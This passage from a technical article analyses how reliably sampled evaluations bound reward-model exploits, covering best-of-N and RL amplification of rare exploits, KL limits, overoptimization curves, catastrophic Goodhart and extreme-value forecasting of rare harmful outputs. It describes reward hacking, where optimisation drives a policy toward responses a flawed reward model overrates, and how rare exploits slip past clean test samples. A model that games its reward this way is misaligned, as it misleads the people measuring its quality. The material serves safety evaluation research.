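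Whichever design the team uses, it should state whether it counted prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers could calculate the rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

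### How far a clean sample should change a reader's mind

An upper limit doesn't tell a reader how much to revise an earlier opinion. For that we need the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the clean result if the reward model is exploitable, divided by its probability if the model is sound. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. For a random sample, "exploitable" and "sound" have to become two specific exploit rates, $p_u$ (unacceptable) and $p_s$ (acceptable), and the ratio is

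$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

Kaur applies this formula to tests that look for harmful answers from AI models, and the arithmetic is the same for exploits. One example uses 520 clean trials, the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests. The likelihood ratio of a 0.1% failure rate to a 0.05% rate is then 0.77, so a reader who had thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the worse one from 50% to about 44%. For 1% against 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability of the worse rate would fall from 50% to 7%. The second drop is larger because a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 trials, so seeing no failures is surprising. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would probably fail once or not at all.

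Kaur compares each failure rate with half that rate because safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement. The ratio depends on this choice. For example, comparing a 0.1% failure rate with a rate of zero gives a ratio of 0.59 after 520 clean trials.

Kaur then calculates how many clean, independent trials a team needs for various claims, again comparing each rate with half of it:

| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
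|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the worse rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If the team's 10,000 responses were independent, they would support every claim in the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 columns and none in the other two. With about 3,450 effective draws, they no longer reduce the odds of a 1-in-1,000 exploit rate tenfold. The numbers in the table are also calculated for a judge that recognizes every exploit, and they all roughly double if it recognizes only half.

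How large a reduction the team needs depends on the stakes. Kaur derives the required ratio as $1/(L\,O_0)$, where $O_0$ is the prior odds that the model is unsafe and $L$ is how many times worse it would be to go ahead with an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If the prior odds are even and $L$ is 100, the odds have to fall by a factor of 100.

Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the practical maximum for a sample. At that size, a clean result can halve the odds only for failure rates above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer failures, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The threshold depends on the assumed maximum, and would be ten times lower with a million independent prompts and a cheap automated judge. It also applies only to passive sampling. A search that adapts to what it finds can provide far more evidence per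 trial if someone has measured how often it succeeds against flawed and sound models.

Kaur also calculates that, for 520 trials, a clean sample and a single observed failure carry equal weight at a rate of 0.133%, or about 1 in 750. Below that rate, the failure counts for more. At 0.1%, for instance, one failure raises the odds of the worse rate by a factor of 1.54, while a clean sample lowers them by a factor of 1.3. Above 0.133%, the clean sample counts for more, which Kaur considers a point in favor of benchmarks.

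The comparison favors benchmarks less than it seems to. As Kaur notes, once the failure rate exceeds about 0.27%, even a single failure in 520 trials is evidence for the better model, because the worse one should have failed more often. A sample with no failures is then just stronger evidence for the same conclusion. This threshold is inversely proportional to the sample size, so for 10,000 independent responses it is about 1 in 14,000.

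### Carrying the limit over to other prompts

All these numbers describe the distribution that the team sampled. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes this point more generally about attack success rates, the share of attacks that get a harmful response from a model. Each rate estimates a quantity that is defined only for a particular distribution of prompts, definition of success and set of testing conditions. If any of these changes, the old rate estimates the wrong quantity.

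The error can be arbitrarily large. Kaur shows this with a case in which all failures lie in a region that the test distribution almost never reaches and the new distribution almost always does. For example, suppose that the reward model overrates every legal memo with invented precedents and makes no other mistakes. If such memos make up 1 in 100,000 of the sampled responses, there is about a 90% chance that the team's 10,000 draws include none. A law firm that used the same reward model to pick answers to its own questions might get an exploit every day. The team's upper limit of 0.03% would still be correct for the distribution it sampled.

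To apply the limit to the new distribution, the team needs an assumption that links the two distributions. For example, it could assume that no prompt-response pair is more than ten times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one. Exploits can then be at most ten times as frequent, so a limit of 0.09% becomes 0.9%. The assumption has to hold for exploits in particular, and the team has never seen one.

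Some evidence suggests that test prompts differ from ordinary ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots. By two measures of text similarity, prompts within the benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This is partly by design, since the benchmarks imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can check how accurate the imitation is.

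The team can avoid most of this difficulty for its prompts by drawing them at random from the set it will train on. The limit then applies to that whole set, including prompts outside the sample. If the team instead picks 500 prompts because they seem interesting, the limit doesn't apply to any larger set of prompts. Random selection can't solve the same problem for responses, because training will change the policy that generates them.

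## How optimization during training weakens the sampling bound

If the team's 10,000 clean responses were independent draws, exploits make up at most 0.03% of the reference policy's responses. Training makes some responses more common and others rarer, so the trained policy could produce exploits far more often than that. The size of the increase depends on the optimization method and is easiest to calculate for best-of-N.

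### What best-of-N can do to a rare exploit

Best-of-N can return an exploit only if at least one of its N draws is an exploit. If the reference policy produces exploits at rate $p$, the probability of this is

$$1-(1-p)^N \le Np.$$

Selection can therefore multiply the exploit rate by at most N. With a limit of 0.03%, exploits make up at most 1.9% of selected responses at N = 64 and at most 30% at N = 1,000. Above about N = 3,300, the product exceeds 100% and no longer limits the share of exploits. The exact expression on the left gives lower limits of 26% at N = 1,000 and 63% at N = 3,333, but it reaches 95% at N = 10,000. The team's whole sample was also 10,000 responses, and at an exploit rate of 0.03%, a sample of that size would contain at least one exploit 95% of the time.

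The clustering of exploits by prompt loosened the team's original limit, but it does not loosen the limit for best-of-N, provided that the team drew its prompts independently and that N is at least 20, the number of responses it drew per prompt. Clustering makes a clean sample less informative, but it also concentrates the exploits in fewer pools, which at least offsets the lost information. (By Jensen's inequality, the chance that a random prompt yields N clean responses is at least the chance that it yields 20 clean responses, raised to the power N/20.) The 26% limit for N = 1,000 therefore holds with 95% confidence however the exploits cluster.

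Best-of-N reaches these limits only if the reward model scores every exploit above every other response. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability of each response under best-of-N. The formula implies that a rare response that outscores a share $u$ of the reference policy's responses becomes about $Nu^{N-1}$ times as common. With N = 64, a response at the 99.9th percentile becomes 60 times as common, one at the 99th percentile 34 times, and one at the 90th percentile only one-twelfth as common. The team counts any clearly bad response that scores above the average for its prompt as an exploit, so heavy selection would make many of its exploits rarer and only those near the top more common.

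### From KL divergence to a limit on exploits

Reinforcement learning has no fixed pool of draws, so a limit on its exploit rate has to come from something else, such as the KL divergence $K$ between the trained policy and the reference policy. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that discarding detail cannot increase the divergence between two distributions. Suppose we discard everything about a response except whether it is an exploit. The reference policy then has two outcomes, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. The trained policy has the same two outcomes with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$, and the divergence between the two pairs cannot exceed $K$:

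$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;K.$$

The largest $q$ that satisfies this inequality is the limit on the trained policy's exploit rate. If every response is an exploit, $q=1$ and the left side becomes $\ln(1/p)$, which is 8.1 nats for $p$ = 0.03%. Once training has moved the policy that far, every response could be an exploit without contradicting the clean sample. The threshold falls to 6.4 nats if the team uses $p$ = 0.16%, its limit when responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.48.

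The limit weakens well before that point. The table compares it with the limit for best-of-N at the same divergence:

| N | KL divergence of best-of-N | Most exploits under best-of-N | Most exploits under any policy with this divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 nats | 0.12% | 12% |
| 64 | 3.2 nats | 1.9% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 26% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 nats | 95% | 100% |

The last two columns differ so much because KL divergence is an average. Best-of-64 cannot make any response more than 64 times as likely. Another policy with the same divergence could make exploits 1,600 times as likely and leave the relative frequencies of all other responses unchanged. A team that knows only the divergence has to allow for an increase that large.

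A larger sample helps, but the required size grows exponentially with the divergence $K$. To rule out a policy that writes nothing but exploits, the team has to show that $p$ is below $e^{-K}$, which by the rule of three takes about $3e^K$ draws with no exploits among them. That is 66,000 draws at 10 nats and 1.5 billion at 20 nats. An all-exploit policy is also the easiest case to rule out. Showing that exploits make up less than 10% of responses at 10 nats would take about $2\times10^{45}$ draws, because the policy could have concentrated its entire divergence on that tenth. Even at 1 nat, it would take 1.7 million.

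A similar figure appears in importance sampling, which estimates an average under a target distribution by drawing from another distribution and weighting each draw by how much likelier the target makes it. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) that about $e^K$ draws are necessary and sufficient when the logarithms of the weights do not vary much. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) uses the same threshold for simulations of rare events. So 10,000 saved responses become too few to predict the trained policy's behavior by reweighting at around 9 nats. The limit is lower for a rare kind of behavior, because Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the relevant divergence is then that of the rare responses alone.

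### How far training moves a policy

The formula for best-of-N's divergence, $\log N-(N-1)/N$, is an upper bound. Earlier papers treated it as exact, but Beirami and colleagues disprove this with a model that has two equally likely answers. For any N, best-of-N can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the reference policy is unlikely to write the same response twice in N draws, which is normal for long answers.

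Once training moves a policy 8.1 nats from the one the team sampled, the team's sample no longer rules out a policy that produces only exploits. Best-of-N needs about 60,000 draws per prompt to reach 10 nats and 1.3 billion to reach 20, but reinforcement learning can move a policy that far without so many draws. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI post, reported a divergence of around 10 nats before true quality began to fall in tasks such as summarization, and OpenAI hoped to go much further with better reward models. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run that reached 10 nats would reach about 40 if it continued for twice as long.

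Some papers measure divergence per response and others per token. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) explains that the divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. *Closing the Loop* (2026), on training language models that reuse their own layers, reports that the divergence rose from 0.013 to 0.084 during a successful run on grade-school math problems. If 0.084 is the figure for a whole response, the team's limit would rise only to about 2.5%, but if it is an average per token, a 100-token response has a divergence of 8.4 nats and no limit remains. A team that wants to keep using a sampling bound during training therefore has to record the divergence per response.

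The divergence is likely to be larger in long runs. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes its experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a low-divergence regime and contrasts them with long runs in which developers let the policy move far from its reference.

In theory, ideal reinforcement learning resembles best-of-N. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) compares best-of-N with the policy that has the highest reward within a divergence budget $K$. If N is $e^K$, the per-token difference between the two approaches zero as responses get longer. The bound $Np$ then reaches 100% at $K=\ln(1/p)$, the same 8.1 nats as before. But the proof assumes that the reward is a sum of scores for neighboring pieces of text, which may not be true of a reward model that scores a whole response. The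 total difference over a long response can also be large even when the difference per token is close to zero.

### Why optimizers move toward exploits

All these limits describe the worst case. A policy could move 8 nats by learning to open every answer with the same odd sentence, without producing any more exploits. If the changes during training were unrelated to exploits, the rate would stay near 0.03%.

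Training against a reward model is different because exploits score highly by definition. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal trained policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, scoring three points higher than a rival response multiplies a response's odds against that rival by 20, even if the scores are wrong. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares the result to the winner's curse in auctions. The winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value, and the winner's error tends to grow with the number of bidders. Likewise, the top response of 1,000 is more likely than the top response of 10 to rank first because of a scoring error.

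Gao and colleagues give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a small reward model of 12 million parameters. Best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the reward model and 0.48 on the gold model. Best-of-100 selected a sentence about a tornado stirring up sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the reward model and −0.34 on the gold model. Best-of-30,000 selected a pothole, described as a "structural vulnerability", which scored slightly higher than the sponge on the gold model. Most people would prefer the sponge, so the gold model probably has exploits of its own.

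Someone who read only the first ten answers to this riddle might well have seen no problem. The tornado sentence was rare under the reference policy, so it appeared only in a larger pool, and it was selected only because its score was faulty.

### Overoptimization curves

Researchers call it overoptimization when further optimization raises the reward model's score but lowers true quality. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022, using GPT-3-era policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. They found that the gold score followed simple curves in $d=\sqrt{K}$:

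$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ determines how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ how fast errors reduce the gain (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty strength). The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The responses are then no better than before optimization, at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, this happens at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

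Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so optimizing against them degraded the gold score less. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started higher, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

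Reinforcement learning uses more divergence than best-of-N for a similar effect, so the divergence at which the gold score peaks for one method does not apply to the other. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-N searches close to the reference policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy produced by the last step. Some changes to a policy also add divergence without affecting the gold score or the reward model's score, and a small, well-chosen change can alter behavior a great deal while adding almost no divergence. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the reward model's score instead of divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Finding that a limit of 6 nats is safe for best-of-N is therefore no evidence about whether the same limit is safe for reinforcement learning.

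The RL curve also fits direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured the policies' quality by how often GPT-4 preferred their answers to human-written ones. The curve fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for the policies' longer answers did not remove the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

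It would help to know that true quality can change direction at most once as N grows, and Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem to this effect for best-of-N and related methods. They call reward hacking inevitable, but the cases they list include steady improvement. They also state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose that responses are good if they score between the 40th and 70th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and worthless otherwise. The share of good responses is 30% without selection, 33% for best-of-2, 4% for best-of-10 and 99% for best-of-5,000, so quality changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold if quality changes direction only once as the score rises. Even then, quality could still be rising at N = 64 in a pilot and fall before N = 1,000.

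Khalaf and colleagues also propose a remedy, an algorithm that finds the N at which true quality peaks. It needs true scores for a set of responses, so it is only as reliable as the judge that provides them. Another remedy is to pick randomly among the N candidates, favoring those with high scores, instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) finds that this softer selection reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor.

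The peak of such a curve also doesn't establish safety from exploits, because the curve shows average quality. If training improves 98% of responses a little and turns 2% into exploits, the average can still go up. A rising gold score therefore doesn't show that exploits have stayed rare, although a falling one is a sign that something has gone wrong.

### How much optimization the preference data can support

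Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues derive theirs, $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,K\}}$, from a very simple model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random fraction $a$ of all responses relevant. The policy sees $M$ comparisons between responses, and then has to choose a relevant one without moving more than $K$ nats from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain in true reward is at most

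$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2aM)\}}.$$

The proof combines two limits. First, a policy that moves only $K$ nats from a reference with normally distributed rewards can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even if it is chosen with full knowledge of the rewards. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2aM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data provide no information about the other responses, so the policy can at best pick the highest-reward response among those $2aM$. The largest of $2aM$ normal draws lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2aM)}$ above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and reward model that come within a constant factor of the bound, including when the labels are noisy.

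To test the law, the researchers drew 600 responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for each of 1,000 real chatbot prompts and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled the pairs. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, then ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with N up to 8,192, or about 8 nats of KL divergence. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score at any N. In the smallest reward models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The pattern held when noise flipped about a third of the labels.

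The evidence is therefore strong for slow, roughly logarithmic growth but weaker for the square root. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% in the same test and fitted slightly better for the smallest models with noisy labels. The larger datasets also covered more prompts, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the experiment does not show the effect of collecting more comparisons on the same prompts. The researchers leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

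The recommended KL limit is near $\ln(aM)$. A lower limit forgoes improvement that the data could support, and a higher one risks overoptimization. In the model, divergence beyond this point brings no further improvement, while the inequality for exploits keeps loosening, which is a good reason to stop there. With $K=\ln(aM)$, the clean sample needed to rule out an all-exploit policy is $3e^K=3aM$ draws, or three times the number of relevant comparisons.

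Nobody knows $a$, which stands for how well comparisons on one prompt inform the choice on another. With 300,000 comparisons, the recommended limit is 12.6 nats if every comparison is relevant to every prompt, and the team would need 900,000 clean draws. If only one in 100 is relevant, the limit is 8.0 nats, and the team would need 9,000. The team's 10,000 draws are enough in the second case but far too few in the first. In both cases, the draws rule out only the most extreme outcome, because the law describes average reward and does not determine the rate of exploits.

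### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty protects against exploits only if the policy must diverge far from the reference policy to gain from them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the divergence needed can be close to zero. The paper treats the reward model's score as true quality plus an error. The error is light-tailed if, under the reference policy, the probability of larger errors falls at least as fast as some exponential, as it does for a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than every exponential.

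Suppose the probability of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$, a heavy-tailed distribution. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them in 1% of responses gains at least 10 points of average score, at a divergence of only 0.15 nats. Producing errors above a million in just one response in 100,000 gives the same gain, at a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the errors were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of responses would take about 5,000 nats.

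Kwa and colleagues prove in general that if the score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average score at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, those policies are on average no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The name suggests more harm than they prove, since average quality doesn't fall but only fails to improve. But the high score comes from rare responses with enormous errors, and one such response could do serious damage in some uses.

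When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the ideal policy favors high quality and high error separately, and true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens. Without independence, quality can stop rising. Kwa and colleagues consider a case in which only responses of middling quality have errors. The highest scores then go to middling responses whose errors happen to raise their scores, and quality stalls at no more than one standard deviation above average, even under strong selection. They suspect that this general kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

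*Catastrophic Goodhart* examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to find out which kind of tail real reward models have. The scores of 16,000 responses written by a Llama model looked approximately normal, and so did the smaller model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens. The larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A search that swaps tokens to raise the score found a string that scored about 1.9 points above the average response, but the Llama model's probability of writing it was around $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the Llama model, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02 points. A KL penalty therefore works very well against exploits like this one, but less well if many similar strings share the same flaw, because their probabilities add up.

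These tests are reassuring about the two reward models, but a light-tailed score only suggests that the error is light-tailed, and 16,000 responses contain almost no information about errors that occur once in a billion. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find heavier tails.

Heavy tails also don't guarantee that training will find the exploits. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses the policy has generated. A run that generates 10 million responses has about a 1% chance of including one that occurs once in a billion, unless earlier training has made it more likely. The danger is greatest if smaller reward model errors of the same kind are common enough to lead the policy gradually toward the large ones.

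Developers can rule out the catastrophic case by bounding the reward, for example by clipping all scores above some maximum. No response can then score high enough to offset its rarity, so a small divergence allows only a small gain in reward. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can distort the objective where extreme outcomes matter, as in stock trading. Clipping also doesn't stop the reward model from giving an exploit its maximum score, and at a divergence of 8.1 nats, the clean sample would still be compatible with a policy that writes only that exploit.

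## Estimating exploits too rare to appear in the sample

The team's 10,000 clean responses would probably look the same whether exploits made up one response in 100,000 or one in a billion. The difference matters once training starts, because a policy would have to diverge from the reference policy by 11.5 nats to write only exploits in the first case and by 20.7 nats in the second.

Counting exploits also hides the differences between prompts that show none in 20 responses. If the team measures a continuous quantity instead, it can see how close each prompt came to failing and how much worse the worst prompts get as it tests more prompts. The team can extrapolate that trend using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate hundred-year floods from a few decades of records.

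### Forecasting from the ten worst prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applied the idea to chat models. It defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled response to it shows some unwanted behavior. This probability is small but positive for many prompts that a model nearly always refuses. The researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens, and tried to use a small set of prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

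They first convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p).$$

This spreads the probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line. One in a million becomes −2.63, 10% becomes −0.83, 50% becomes 0.37 and 99% becomes 4.60. The forecast probability stays below 100% however far the team extrapolates the score.

Extreme value theory allows three types of limit for the highest of many random values. One is the Gumbel distribution, under which the share $S(\psi)$ of prompts that score above $\psi$ falls exponentially once $\psi$ is high. Its logarithm is then a straight line:

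$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores by least squares. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the score that one prompt in $n$ should exceed, $\psi_n=-(\ln n+b)/a$, and $p=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$ converts that score back into a probability. They chose the Gumbel type partly by analogy with the scaling laws of language model training, so the straight line is more of an educated guess than a derived result.

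The main test used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability, among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, that the model would write one particular sentence of harmful instructions. The Gumbel method's forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of only the top ten, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. For someone who wants to know whether a system is safe, how often the forecasts are too low matters more than their average error. The baseline was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

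The forecast errors varied widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. For the average error to reach 1.7 orders of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. For forecasts to 10,000 prompts, raising the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the Gumbel method's error from 2.15 orders of magnitude to 1.29. The baseline's error barely changed, because its fit depends mostly on typical prompts, which are a poor guide to the worst ones.

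The gap was wider for forecasts of how common very bad prompts are, meaning prompts that elicit a harmful keyword with more than a set probability. These prompts are so rare that the test set would be expected to contain none. The Gumbel method's average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with between 3.3 and 4.0 for the baseline.

In most of these experiments, the researchers computed the elicitation probability directly instead of sampling responses, since a language model assigns a probability to any given sentence. In a smaller experiment, they estimated it by drawing 100 to 500 responses per prompt and checking each for a keyword. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when using the highest probability seen so far. The errors were probably smaller in this experiment partly because the probabilities were larger,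 which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

### An invented example for a reward model

The team can't apply this method to its existing results because all of its estimated probabilities are zero, and zero has no logarithm. The shortcut doesn't help either, because it requires the text of an exploit and the team hasn't found one.

What the team can do is measure a milder fault that occurs often enough to show up. Suppose it calls a response overrated if the reward model scores it above a reference answer that the judge prefers. It draws 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and estimates, for each prompt, the chance that a response is overrated. The highest estimate is 10% and the tenth-highest is 2%. For simplicity, the line here passes through those two points instead of all ten:

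| Share of prompts at or above this level | Score $\psi$ | Chance that a response is overrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.36 | 2% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | −0.83 | 10% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.30 | 26% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.23 | 45% (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.53 to the score. In the sample, the reward model overrated at most 10% of the responses to any prompt. If the training set contains 100,000 prompts, the team should expect it to overrate almost half the responses to the worst one, which they could not have predicted by counting exploits.

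Small sampling differences can change the forecast a lot, though. If the top prompt's true chance of producing an overrated response were 7%, the team could easily see either 5 or 10 overrated responses out of 100. Seeing 5 instead of 10 would lower the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts from 45% to 17%.

Noise can even produce a tail where none exists. If responses to every prompt had the same 1% chance of being overrated, about 18 of the 1,000 prompts would still show four or more overrated responses, and the team would fit its line to random variation. It can avoid this by drawing new responses to the top prompts and using only those in the fit. Even then, a forecast of overrated responses does not by itself predict exploits, because a reward model may overrate many responses slightly and none of them badly.

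### Whether the tail continues

The last two rows of the table depend on the line staying straight beyond the data. The shape of a tail is described by its tail index $\xi$, which is zero for an exponential tail, positive for a heavier one and negative for one with an upper limit. The Gumbel method can work with only ten values because it fixes $\xi$ at zero, but ten values are too few to check whether zero is right. The usual estimate of $\xi$ from $k$ extreme values has a standard error of about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, which is about 0.3 when $\xi$ is zero and $k$ is ten. With the same starting point and scale, a $\xi$ of −0.3 would change the 45% forecast to 14%, and a $\xi$ of +0.3 would change it to 98%.

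Larger samples can mislead too. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measured the toxicity of text from four open models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index by 0.28. The pilot data passed a standard test of fit, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two tails takes about 1,570 extreme values from each.

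Two other false alarms in the same study are relevant to reward models. The toxicity scores ran from 0 to 1 and piled up near 1, which made light tails look heavy until Zhou converted the scores to log-odds. A team that clips its reward scores could have the same problem, so it should fit the unclipped scores. Zhou also tried five cutoffs for what counts as extreme, and a difference between two models appeared at one cutoff but not at the neighboring ones. Readers can't notice this if a team reports only one cutoff.

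Even a perfect fit can't rule out a change beyond the data. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version of this for best-of-N. Suppose that two reward models behave identically except on the top share $\delta$ of responses to each prompt, ranked by score. With quality measured from 0 to 1, the average quality of the responses they select can differ by at most

$$1-(1-\delta)^N\le N\delta.$$

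If $\delta$ is 1 in 100,000, the difference at N = 1,000 is at most 0.01, but at N = 100,000 it can be 0.63. A team that tested only up to N = 1,000 would see nearly the same curve for both models. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising quality curve beyond the number of responses tested.

### Importance sampling and activation extrapolation

Forecasting extrapolates from prompts that nearly fail. Another approach is to estimate the tiny probability directly. Wu and Hilton (2024) named this problem low probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Given a model, a formally specified distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output, the task is to estimate how often the property occurs when it is too rare to appear in a random sample.

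The experiments were deliberately small. They used language models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token as its top prediction for the next token. The researchers selected tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and measured the true rates on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost always have found nothing.

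One solution is importance sampling, the reweighting technique mentioned earlier, with inputs drawn from a distribution $Q$ under which the event is more common. If $P$ is the original distribution, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{event}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{event}]\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\text{event}]$ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Suppose the event occurs once in a million inputs under $P$, and $Q$ makes every input that triggers it 10,000 times as likely. About 655 of the 65,536 draws will then trigger it. Each counts for only one ten-thousandth, which brings the estimate back to one in a million.

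Finding a good $Q$ is the hard part. One of Wu and Hilton's two methods uses gradients to estimate how much each input token raises the target's probability, treating the tokens as independent. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, with steps adapted from a well-known method for jailbreaking chatbots. They note that any attack method can become an importance sampler if one can compute the ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$. But if the attack finds no triggering input, the estimate is zero, and the result is another failed search.

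Activation extrapolation avoids the search. The researchers record the network's activations just before its final layer for $n$ ordinary inputs and split each activation into two uncorrelated parts. They treat the parts as independent and combine every first part with every second part, which gives $n^2$ synthetic activations, or over four billion from 65,536 inputs. The estimate is the share of these synthetic activations that would produce the target token.

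Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation in these tests, and both did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because it can work where search is hopeless. For example, finding an input that produces a chosen output of the cryptographic function SHA-256 is infeasible, but it is easy to estimate how often that output occurs by treating the function's outputs as random. In principle, similar reasoning could assign a nonzero probability to an exploit that no search would find.

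### Multilevel splitting

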